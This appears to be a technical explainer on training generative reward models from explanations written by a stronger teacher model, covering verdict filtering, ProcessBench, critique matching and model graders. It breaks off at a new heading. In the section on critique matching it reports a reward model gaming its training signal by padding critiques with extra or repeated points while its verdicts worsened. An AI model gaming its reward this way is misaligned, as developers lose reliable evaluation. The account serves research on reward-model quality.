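# Generating reward-model training data with explanations from a strong language model

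## Reward models and why they are trained on written explanations

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares the outputs of another model. Developers need one because much of what they want from a language model, such as a helpful tone or a sound argument, can't be computed with a formula. They train the reward model on examples of better and worse outputs and use its scores instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns from their choices. An algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy during this training, so that its answers score higher. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits this technique with the success of ChatGPT.

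A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy. In Best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to one question and a program keeps the answer with the highest reward-model score. The right answer may well be among the N, but the program discards it if a wrong one scores higher. Reward-model errors do more harm in reinforcement learning, because it pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

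### Scores, steps and written verdicts

A scalar reward model outputs a single number. Its builders usually take a language model and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into a score $r(x, y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The standard training data are preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Call the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the probability that the chosen answer wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

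$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen answer scores two points higher, its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score from such a model is meaningful only when compared with another score.

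In mathematics, a program can label a solution correct or incorrect by checking its final answer. The reward model then learns from single labeled solutions, and its output $r$ is the estimated probability that a solution is correct. The loss is $-\log r$ for a correct solution and $-\log(1 - r)$ for an incorrect one. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a scalar reward model this way on grade-school word problems.

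The scalar reward model gave a score of 0.999 to a wrong solution to the problem. In the problem, Tim replaces a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month with streaming. Netflix costs him 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but he gets 20% off for bundling the two. The task is to calculate how much he saves each month. The solution calculates the bundle price as 10 × 80% = 8 dollars, adds Netflix to get 18, and subtracts that from 60 to get 42. This counts the price of only one of the two bundled services. The bundle actually costs 20 × 80% = 16 dollars, so streaming costs 26 dollars in total and Tim saves 34.

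If this solution had been in the training set, that score would have given a loss of about 6.9, ten times the loss of a 50-50 guess. Training would have lowered the score without identifying the word "each" as the source of the error.

A process reward model helps locate the error by scoring every step of a solution. Its training data has a label for each step, typically "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect". In this example, the first step labeled "incorrect" would be the one that prices the bundle at 8 dollars, but the label wouldn't explain why the price is wrong.

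A generative reward model writes its evaluation out as text and ends with a verdict, for instance Yes or No to the question whether the answer is correct. It can learn through the ordinary training objective of a language model, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training text for a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ consists of an explanation with tokens $v_1, \dots, v_T$, followed by a verdict $c$. The loss on that text is

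$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t}) \;-\; \log p(c \mid x, y, v)$$

The sum covers the explanation and the last term covers the verdict, so a hundred-token explanation contributes a hundred terms and the verdict contributes one. The formula does not depend on whether the explanation is true, so training will teach the model false reasons as well as sound ones. The trained model writes an explanation for each new solution, then scores the solution by the probability it assigns to Yes. Zhang and colleagues averaged this probability over 32 sampled explanations. For the streaming solution, the average was 0.0015, and the explanation they print correctly identifies the fault.

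These kinds of reward model overlap. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classifies reward models separately by the form of their output (a number or a critique, meaning an explanation that names strengths and faults), by its granularity (the whole answer or each step), and by whether they rate one answer or compare two. For example, the generative reward model of Zhang and colleagues goes through a solution step by step in its explanation but gives one score for the whole solution.

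### Why a label is thin supervision

A label of correct or incorrect carries at most one bit of information. The streaming solution would get the same "incorrect" label if the error were in the price of Netflix or in the final subtraction. A preference label also carries at most one bit, and *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes lucky guesses a problem when a reward model is trained by reinforcement learning. A model that solves mathematics problems seldom reaches the right number by luck, but a reward model choosing between two answers will often choose correctly even after a worthless critique, and training then reinforces the critique along with the choice.

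Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, break a comparison down into decisions: which criteria matter, which answer is better under each criterion, and how these judgements combine into a preference. The preference label supervises only the last of these. They first trained a generative reward model to imitate evaluations written by a larger language model, then rewarded it when its own evaluations reached the right verdict. This second stage raised verdict accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. When they also supervised the choice of criteria and the judgement under each, verdict accuracy reached 76.68% and criterion accuracy 65.75%. The references for the criteria were human comments that another language model had put into a structured form, so the absolute criterion accuracies deserve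 some caution. This is less of a concern for the four-point fall, because both stages of the model were scored against the same references.

Scalar reward models have a similar problem. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues note in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) that they quickly overfit to superficial features of the training set. Some of the benchmark scores that Chen and colleagues collect fit this account. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model with 27 billion parameters, scores 93.8% on RewardBench, a general test of preference prediction, but only 67.3% on RM-Bench, which penalises models swayed by style. Chen and colleagues' generative model, with 8 billion parameters, scores 87.2% on RewardBench and 75.7% on RM-Bench. Industrial developers have also addressed unsound reasoning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is the technical report on a language model trained with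 a generative reward model, and it describes a second model that cuts the reward whenever a correct preference rests on flawed logic. In an internal comparison over 200 training steps, this addition improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

A reward model that writes explanations is not always the better one to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing against two kinds of judge, one that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and one that outputs only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the reference labels on a fixed test set, but the answer-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 961 under the answer-only judge and at 803 under the reasoning judge.

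This result is best read narrowly, because the two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, and the reference evaluator that rated the policies was itself an answer-only model, which may have favoured policies trained with answer-only judges. A smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Another of their results suggests that, at least in their setting, imitating a stronger model's explanations is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning against labels. A 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference labels 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after imitating the written reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning on the verdict alone.

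### How language models came to write the explanations

The annotators who label the data could also write the explanations, but human annotation is expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single item of human preference data costs about one dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while the same item from a language model costs less than one cent. At those prices, labels for the 109,000 pairs that Chen and colleagues assembled would cost about $109,000 or more from people and under $1,100 from a model. Writing an explanation also takes an annotator longer than choosing a label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, a study of reward models for images, call human explanations prohibitively expensive at scale, and Li and colleagues had them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. Zhang and colleagues add that the work becomes harder as well as more expensive once models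 surpass the people who check them. Even when human explanations are available as references, *Judging the Justification* (2026) argues that comparing a model's explanation with a reference does not necessarily establish whether the explanation supports the model's own verdict.

By then, language models had been writing evaluations for some years. In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic had a language model criticise and revise answers according to written principles, then choose between pairs of answers. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in this kind of training. In 2024, Ye and colleagues gave reward models critiques written by language models as an additional input, and Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model to write explanations itself. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro as the teacher, the model that writes the explanations used as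 training data, and models from the smaller Gemma family as the students, which are trained on those explanations. In January 2026, *CE-RM* described distilling reasoning from leading models into preference data as a common approach, alongside a variant in which the student writes its own candidate evaluations and keeps those that agree with the labels. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3.5-397B as their teacher and discarded every evaluation whose verdict contradicted the known label, a step this report calls verdict filtering. Some developers use no separate teacher. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy also serves as its own generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles with only a small set of human annotations.

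Explanations from a model are cheap, but they can contain systematic errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, whereas model feedback has little noise but much bias. Random mistakes in a large set of explanations tend to cancel out. But if the teacher model consistently misreads a certain kind of error, the misreading recurs throughout the data, and the student model is likely to learn it.

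### Three prompts for one problem

How often a teacher goes wrong depends in part on what it knows when it writes. For the streaming problem, developers could give it any of three prompts. A judgement prompt asks for an evaluation and supplies no answer:

> Here are a word problem and a proposed solution, which arrives at 42. Check the solution step by step, then state whether its answer is correct, Yes or No.

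A verdict-supplied prompt includes the conclusion and asks for the reasons, a practice also called hinting:

> Here are a word problem and a proposed solution, which gives the answer 42. The solution is incorrect. Explain why, step by step, and end with the verdict No.

A reference-supplied prompt includes a correct solution but not the verdict:

> Here are a word problem and a proposed solution that arrives at 42. In a correct solution, the bundle costs (10 + 10) × 80% = 16 dollars, streaming costs 26 dollars in all, and Tim saves 34 dollars. Use the correct solution to check the proposed one step by step. Then state whether the proposed answer is correct, Yes or No.

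The wording of these three prompts is illustrative, but each has a counterpart in published work. Zhang and colleagues used a judgement prompt for an untrained judge and a prompt that included a reference for their training data. Wang and colleagues put the verdict in the teacher's prompt, in a line that begins "Hint: human preference is". In both studies, the student's input contains only the material to be evaluated, so the student has to learn to write the explanation without the extra information the teacher had.

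The prompts leave the teacher with different work to do. Under the judgement prompt, it can miss the word "each", as the scalar reward model apparently did, and label the solution correct. The verdict-supplied prompt prevents that wrong verdict, but the teacher still has to find the error, and it must describe one even if it fails to find the real one. The correct solution in the third prompt nearly reveals the verdict, because the two answers, 42 and 34, differ. It also shows where the calculations diverge.

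A sound explanation, close to the one that the trained reward model of Zhang and colleagues wrote, would run as follows:

> The bundle contains two services at 10 dollars each, so it costs 20 dollars before the discount and 16 after it. The solution counts only one of them. Streaming costs 26 dollars in all and the saving is 34. Verdict: No.

Compare an invented alternative:

> The discount applies to Netflix as well, so Netflix costs 8 dollars. The solution charges the full 10. Streaming costs 16 dollars in all and the saving is 44. Verdict: No.

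The problem includes no discount on Netflix, and the second explanation repeats the mistake it should have caught. Its verdict is still correct, so filtering by verdict would keep the explanation.

Real models produce such text. Zhang and colleagues print a sample output in which a reward model evaluates an attempt to simplify √53. The attempt rewrites √53 as √(49 + 4), which is valid, and then as √49 + √4, which is invalid, to get 9. The reward model marks the valid step wrong on the grounds that √53 is a prime number, and the invalid step wrong only because it follows from the first, yet its final verdict is correct. In another sample, it marks down a step for not converting 90 minutes into hours, although the step did so, before identifying a real error one line later. Both outputs come from a student model, and nothing printed with them shows whether it learned to produce such explanations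 from its teacher's. Anyone who builds such a training set has to decide beforehand what information the teacher will have, and therefore which of the three prompts yields explanations worth training on.

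## What it means for generated feedback to be accurate, and how it is measured

We can't tell from the verdicts alone which of the three prompts produces explanations worth training on. For example, both the sound explanation of the streaming solution and the one with the invented Netflix discount end in the correct verdict, No.

An explanation has to meet four requirements. Its verdict must be correct, and its stated reasons must be true. The reasons must also be decisive, meaning that they settle whether the solution is correct, and the verdict must follow from them. The four invented explanations below all evaluate the solution that gives Tim's saving as 42 dollars instead of 34, and each fails a different requirement.

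| Explanation | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| The solution counts only one of the two bundled services. With both, Tim saves 34 dollars. Verdict: Yes. | The verdict is wrong. |
| The solution counts only one of the two bundled services. With both, the bundle costs 15 dollars after the discount and Tim saves 35. Verdict: No. | One reason is false. The bundle costs 16 dollars. |
| The solution gives its answer as 42, without a unit, so the answer is incomplete. Verdict: No. | The reason is not decisive. With a unit, the answer would still be wrong. |
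| The bundle contains two services at 10 dollars each, and the solution charges 8 dollars for it. Streaming is cheaper than cable, so 42 is wrong. Verdict: No. | The verdict does not follow. Cheaper streaming is no reason to reject 42. |

Verdict filtering would discard the explanation that ends in Yes and keep the other three. A wrong verdict always comes with another failure, because a verdict that follows from true and decisive reasons must be right. In the table, the wrong verdict contradicts the reasons given for it. An explanation can have any of the other failures and still reach the right verdict, so verdict accuracy (the share of verdicts that match the known labels) can be much higher than explanation accuracy (the share of explanations whose reasons are true and decisive).

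Some developers build these distinctions into their prompts. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check another model's step-by-step evaluation of a mathematical solution. The prompt covers wrong labels, right labels with incorrect or incomplete reasoning, and whether the final conclusion follows from the analysis of the steps.

### Agreement with labels

Verdict accuracy is the easiest measure to calculate, since a program can do it without assessing the reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much verdict accuracy leaves out. Experts with PhD-level mathematical training judged whether each of 888 proofs written by language models was valid and marked the errors. The researchers then had eleven models evaluate the same proofs, and scored the evaluations both on the verdict alone and on the verdict together with the rationale and the location of the error.

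GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 73.3% on the invalid proofs when only the verdict counted, but 55.1% when its reasons also had to agree with the experts' annotations. On the valid proofs it scored 78.9% both ways, presumably because an evaluation that reports no error contains little else that could be wrong. Across all eleven models, the score on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points when the reasons counted too.

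Labels can also help to test whether an explanation supports its verdict. Several older measures train a second model to predict the label with and without the explanation, and score the explanation by the improvement. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *RORA* that an explanation can score highly on such measures just by restating the answer. On a set of true-or-false questions, human-written explanations scored 0.121 on a simple measure of this kind, while sentences that only stated the answer scored 0.673. Their method identifies the words that give the answer away and trains the predicting model not to rely on them. It gave the human explanations 0.115 and the bare statements 0.038. Even this corrected score doesn't directly test whether an explanation is true, because the invented discount on Netflix, if it existed, would support the verdict No just as well as the real fault does.

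### Locating the first wrong step

A model that has to point to the error is less likely to succeed by luck than one that only has to answer Yes or No. *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), applies this principle to 3,400 solutions that twelve language models wrote for problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. For each solution, the model being tested must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. For the streaming solution, the right answer is the number of the step that gives the bundle's price as 8 dollars. A model that chose the final subtraction would get no credit, even though it had correctly judged the solution to be flawed. Researchers still use the test, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports results on it.

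The ProcessBench score combines two accuracies. Let $a_f$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and $a_c$ the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_c}{a_f + a_c}$$

With $a_f = 0.6$ and $a_c = 0.9$, the score is 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.75. The difference is much larger for a model that accepts every solution, whose accuracies of 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0. Real reward models can come close to this. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one that accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions in the hardest part of ProcessBench but found the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, which gave it a score of 7.7%.

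The same researchers found that Best-of-N can hide such weaknesses. They trained process reward models on step labels from three sources: people, a language model that judged each step, and an automatic method that completes a solution several times from each step and checks whether the final answers are correct.

| Source of the step labels | ProcessBench score | Accuracy in Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
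| People | 56.5% | 64.9% |
| Language model | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| Automatic completions | 40.1% | 65.9% |

Best-of-8 reverses the order, but by such small margins that the reversal may be chance. More importantly, a 16-point gap on ProcessBench almost disappears in the Best-of-8 scores. Best-of-N checks only the final answer of the chosen solution, so it does not penalize a reward model for accepting flawed steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

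ProcessBench is also limited as a test of explanations, because it scores which step a model marks as wrong without checking the model's reason. A model that rejected the bundle price because it misread the discount as 25% would still get full marks.

Kong and colleagues report that language models' proofs often contain minor slips, such as notation errors, before the error that invalidates the argument. Their experts therefore read every proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. Zheng and colleagues instead stop at the first error because later steps are hard to label. A later calculation may be valid in itself but use a wrong number from an earlier line.

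The labels are least certain on the hardest problems. Three experts with doctoral-level training examined each ProcessBench solution, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Even among the flawed solutions they kept for Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8%. The discarded solutions were probably harder than average, so the test may under-represent the errors that are hardest to find.

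### Human audit

In a human audit, people read the explanations and judge whether the reasons are sound. An audit can cover all four properties, and researchers use audits to check the automatic measures. But auditors make mistakes too. In *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), two postgraduates checked critiques point by point, and a third reviewed their work and settled disagreements. Another postgraduate then did the same task on a random sample of 100 points and matched the settled labels 85% to 90% of the time. Audits are also expensive, so they are usually small and give only rough estimates. If auditors approve 42 of 49 explanations, or 86%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 93%.

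Researchers can check feedback more easily if they plant the error themselves. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a language model compares two answers, one containing a planted error, and a second model checks the first model's rationale. The rationale counts as correct only if it identifies that error. One that only praises the better answer in general terms, or names a different error, counts as wrong.

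This is a strict test of whether the reason is decisive, but it has two weaknesses. A rationale fails if it identifies a real error other than the planted one. The criteria also don't penalize false claims of error, so a rationale could pass by naming the planted error among several invented ones.

### A second model as grader

Most explanations have no planted error to check against, so developers often have a second language model grade them directly. For example, GPT-4o graded the rationales from Con-J, a generative reward model.

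In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to analyse proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1. They first rewarded it for scores close to those of mathematical experts, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if the faults it listed were invented. The experts then rated the quality of the analyses, and the researchers used these ratings to train a grader that checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the reward by the grader's rating, so an analysis rated 0 earned nothing even if its score was right.

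On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so measuring only score accuracy would have missed the improvement. The size of the improvement is less certain because the grader that measured it also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from analyses that suit this particular grader.

Graders that check only the reported faults can also miss errors that an evaluation overlooked. Under a prompt from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the grader has to check each reported fault and decide whether the score fits those faults, but it does not have to check what the evaluation accepted as correct. If an evaluation reported no faults in the streaming solution and gave it full marks, it would pass, because it contains no false fault and its score fits its findings. The training method of Shao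 and colleagues addresses this by using an expert's score, since an evaluation that misses a serious error gets the score wrong.

Model graders also tend to be lenient. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three of them on explanations of why a request was denied. An exact check could show whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed. Asked whether the reasons were correct, the graders gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that passed the exact check from those that failed. Given one of each, a grader rated the passing one higher about 56% to 62% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

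Each denial had several reasons, so an explanation could give a true reason and still fail the check by omitting another. This partly excuses the graders, but their ratings also barely correlated with the study's separate measure of fidelity.

A more specific question worked better. When asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna ranked such pairs correctly 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. The same kind of question shows that the complaint about the missing unit in the streaming solution does not identify the error, because adding the unit would not make 42 correct.

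A grader may also make the same mistakes as the teacher. If both overlook the word "each" in the streaming problem, the grader will approve an explanation that accepts the answer 42. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found signs of shared errors in evaluations of legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The model graders agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators, and they overrated the hardest step, the assessment of proportionality.

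*AudioProcessBench* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by using annotator models from two families, Gemini and Qwen. The kind of human review an example receives depends on whether the models agree. Using different families seems sensible, but given the legal results, agreement between models should not replace human review.

Graders are far more reliable when they have an expert's analysis to compare with. Kong and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the experts' annotations and used it to grade the evaluations in their study. Its grades agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. When the same model evaluated the proofs without the annotations, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. Comparing an explanation with a good analysis is evidently much easier than producing the analysis.

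### Matching points to a human critique

Critique matching uses this advantage. A language model breaks the generated critique and a human critique into separate points and counts how many they share. With $n_g$ points in the generated critique, $n_h$ in the human one and $m$ matches, the measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{n_g}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{n_h}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

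Suppose a reward model's critique of a pair of answers contains four points, a person's contains three, and two match. Precision is 2/4 = 0.5, recall is 2/3 = 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. Padding the model's critique with extra points lowers precision, and leaving out points that the person made lowers recall.

This method's weakness is that it treats the human critique as complete. If one of the reward model's two unmatched points is true but the person didn't mention it, it still counts against precision. Sun and colleagues avoid this by defining precision as the share of points that are factually true, whether or not the reference critique contains them. By that definition, human critiques in their data had a precision of 87.6%, compared with 71.9% for critiques by language models. Recall was 48.7% for the human critiques and 53.3% for the models'.

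The human critiques were also much shorter, averaging 3.3 points against 8.1. People seem to make fewer false points but also leave more out. The recall figures need some caution because GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques that defined a complete critique. A person who made only the decisive point would score poorly on recall against a GPT-4 critique with seven points.

### Matching against direct grading on 49 cases

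In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared critique matching with direct grading on 49 cases from HelpSteer3, a collection of preference data that includes human critiques. Each case had a prompt, two answers, a human critique and a critique by a generative reward model. The researchers labeled each generated critique by hand as correct or incorrect, then tested how often automatic methods reproduced their labels.

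In direct grading, a language model rated the generated critique's accuracy from 0 to 1, given the prompt and the answers. In critique matching, it compared the generated critique with the human one. One version of the matching covered all points, while another covered only core points, which were strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. If the human critique identified a fatal error, that error was the only point that counted. Matching points also had to concern the same answer, so praise for answer A could not match praise for answer B.

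| Language model | Direct grading | Matching all points (F1) | Matching core points (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

Matching is much more accurate than direct grading, especially with the cheaper models. GPT-5-mini agreed with the hand labels in 42 of the 49 cases when it used core matching, but in only 24 when it graded directly, which is about chance. GPT-4o-mini did much worse than chance when it graded directly. This could happen if it approved nearly every critique in a set where most are flawed, which would fit the leniency found elsewhere.

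The differences between the versions of matching are too small to show which is better, since one case changes the result by two percentage points. The best result, 93.9%, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with recall over all points, one case ahead of its F1 over core points. Matching also had an advantage over direct grading, because direct graders did not see the human critique. If the researchers relied on that critique when they assigned their labels, the comparison favoured matching further.

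Wang and colleagues then used critique matching, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate how often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique. In one example, a reward model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right one because it considers both factually correct and that one better structured. According to the human critique, the other answer contains historical errors. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, the rate of right verdicts with flawed critiques was 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter version of the generative reward model RM-R1, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

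These figures appear to be percentages of the correct verdicts, not of all judgements. Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses the preferred answer in 82% of HelpSteer3 comparisons but, if so, it also gives a sound critique in only about 61% of all comparisons. When a verdict was wrong, the critique was almost always flawed too, as expected, since true and decisive reasons seldom lead to a wrong verdict.

The mismatch rates are estimates, and they are probably too high because a critique that rests on a valid point missing from the human critique counts as flawed. The matching also disagreed with the hand labels in 4 of the 49 cases. Errors of this size could shift the rates by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gap between the RM-R1 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and correcting them is unlikely to bring the rates near zero.

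In mathematics, the researchers compared models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with correct solutions and seldom found a right answer with invalid reasoning. Like Li and colleagues, they suggest this is because a lucky guess is seldom right when there are more than two possible answers.

This seems right for easier problems, but less so for hard ones. Among solutions with a correct final answer, ProcessBench's experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to problems from MATH (the collection from which MATH-500 comes), and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which both contain Olympiad-level problems. The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because ProcessBench's solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, and a wrong step may be a minor slip. Still, the harder the problem, the weaker a correct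 final answer is as evidence of sound reasoning.

Finally, Wang and colleagues used critique matching to train reward models by reinforcement learning. A wrong verdict earned nothing. A right verdict earned 1, plus a bonus if the F1 over core points was above 0.5, so the critique with an F1 of 0.57 would have qualified. Where the training data had no human critiques, another trained model predicted the bonus. Compared with a reward for the verdict alone, this raised the verdict accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 from 71.25% to 73.81%. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the higher average, which does not match the seven scores it lists.)

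Training also exposed weaknesses in the measure. An early version rewarded recall, and the reward model learned to write too many points, which raised its reward while its benchmark results got worse. Switching to F1 removed that incentive, but in long training runs the model began to repeat identical points, and its reward for critiques rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then changed the matching prompt so that any critique that makes the same point several times scores zero.

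## Asking for judgement without giving the answer

A judgement prompt gives the teacher only the input the student will get later, so the teacher must produce its own verdict. If the developers have a label, they use it only afterwards, for verdict filtering.

### From the prompt to a training example

The prompt supplies the material, the criteria and an output format. A typical prompt, from Wang and colleagues' study that tested critique matching, contains the conversation so far and two responses, marked A and B. It assigns the model the role of impartial judge and specifies tags to enclose the critique. Li and colleagues use a format with a critique followed by the letter A or B. The order matters because a language model generates text from left to right, so the verdict can depend on the critique only if the critique comes first. A fixed format also lets a program find the verdict, which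 is necessary for filtering.

The criteria can be a phrase or a full rubric. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) told their teacher that a good response is helpful, relevant and concise, but need not be polite. They also told it to look for missing information. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) attached a rubric to every example, using templates or GPT-4.1 mini to produce the missing ones. Training a student without rubrics lowered its accuracy on RM-Bench from 83.5% to 76.3%.

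A prompt can ask the model for an absolute judgement of one response, such as correct or incorrect, or for a choice between two. The order of the two responses can affect the choice. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, measured this effect for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on HelpSteer2, a collection of responses rated by people. The model chose the better response 65.5% of the time on average, but chose it in both orders for only 56.5% of the pairs. Developers therefore shuffle the order in their training data.

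They also decide how many explanations to sample. With some randomness in sampling, the teacher writes a different explanation each time, so one attempt may succeed where another fails. The methods below use one to fifteen samples.

Verdict filtering comes last. Its labels may come from people who compared the responses, from a checker that compared a final answer with the known one, or from developers who deliberately made one response worse than another. These labels are sometimes wrong because people disagree, a checker accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right number, or a response meant to be worse turns out just as good. When the label is wrong, the filter discards the correct explanations.

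### The first methods

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Two years later, several groups used model-written critiques to train reward models, at first without filtering them.

Ye and colleagues attached a critique to every response in 5,000 preference pairs that people had labeled. The teacher model saw one response at a time, without the label, and wrote a short paragraph on its helpfulness and correctness. The critiques contained no verdict to check, and the researchers kept them all. A scalar reward model then read the prompt, the response and the critique and output a score. This model wasn't trained to write critiques, so the teacher also had to write one for every response in the test set.

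The results depended heavily on the teacher. For a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised the average over the four RewardBench categories from 49.7% to 58.0%. Critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 47.0%. Command R, a model that had already learned from preference data, reached 69.5% without critiques. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised that score by one point, and those of the other five teachers lowered it by between 4 and 8 points.

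The critiques also contained many false statements. By the precision measure of Sun and colleagues, 63% of the points made by LLaMA2-7B-Chat were true. The figure was 77% for Command R+, the best of the five teachers that Ye and colleagues scored this way.

The paper equates one pair with high-quality critiques to 40 ordinary pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave better results than 200,000 pairs without critiques. This is the most favourable ratio; 5,000 pairs with Command R+'s critiques matched about 90,000 ordinary pairs, a ratio of 18. The teacher also helped at test time, so these ratios are a poor guide to what a student would learn from the critiques alone.

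Ankner and colleagues trained the student to write critiques itself. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct first chose the better of two responses, and this choice became the label. It then critiqued each response separately, using a prompt that did not reveal the choice. The prompt forbade numerical scores, so the critiques again contained no verdict. The researchers did not filter the critiques. The student learned to imitate them, then wrote its own for the whole training set. After that, it learned to score responses using its own critiques as input.

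Compared with scalar reward models, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter student and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The gains in Best-of-16 were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points in win rate against another model's answers. The RewardBench gains depended heavily on having the student rewrite the critiques. When students learned to score from the teacher's critiques but had only their own at test time, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller student, more than its whole gain, and by 3.03 points for the larger one.

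Such critiques can miss a flawed definition, as one sample output shows. A user asks what "perfect information" means in a strategy game, and the worse of two responses defines it as all players having the same information at the same time. That definition would also cover players who all know equally little. The smaller student's critique still describes it as accurate, and its main objection is to two unnecessary paragraphs.

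In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe Critic-RM, a method in which a model writes its own training data instead of using a stronger teacher. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10, without seeing which response was preferred. The researchers added a filter that kept a pair of responses only if the preferred one had the higher average score. Most labels came from people, and those for mathematics came from an answer checker.

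This filter works on averages, so a critique with a mistaken score passes if the others outweigh it. The researchers therefore added a second step, in which the model either merged the critiques into summaries or rated them and kept the best two. They then trained the same model to write critiques and to score responses.

Critic-RM reached 89.6% on RewardBench with summaries and 90.5% with ranking. With the same preference pairs, a scalar reward model reached 86.4% and a re-creation of Ankner and colleagues' method reached 87.6%. Critic-RM's accuracy dropped when the researchers left out the filter, particularly on trick questions. The critiques seem to have become more useful too. On CriticBench, which tests critique and correction, a small model that revised its answers using Critic-RM's critiques reached up to 74.3% accuracy, against 67.0% with critiques by the untrained Llama model. Better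 verdicts may account for part of this gain, since knowing that an answer is wrong helps even without a sound reason.

### Labels by construction

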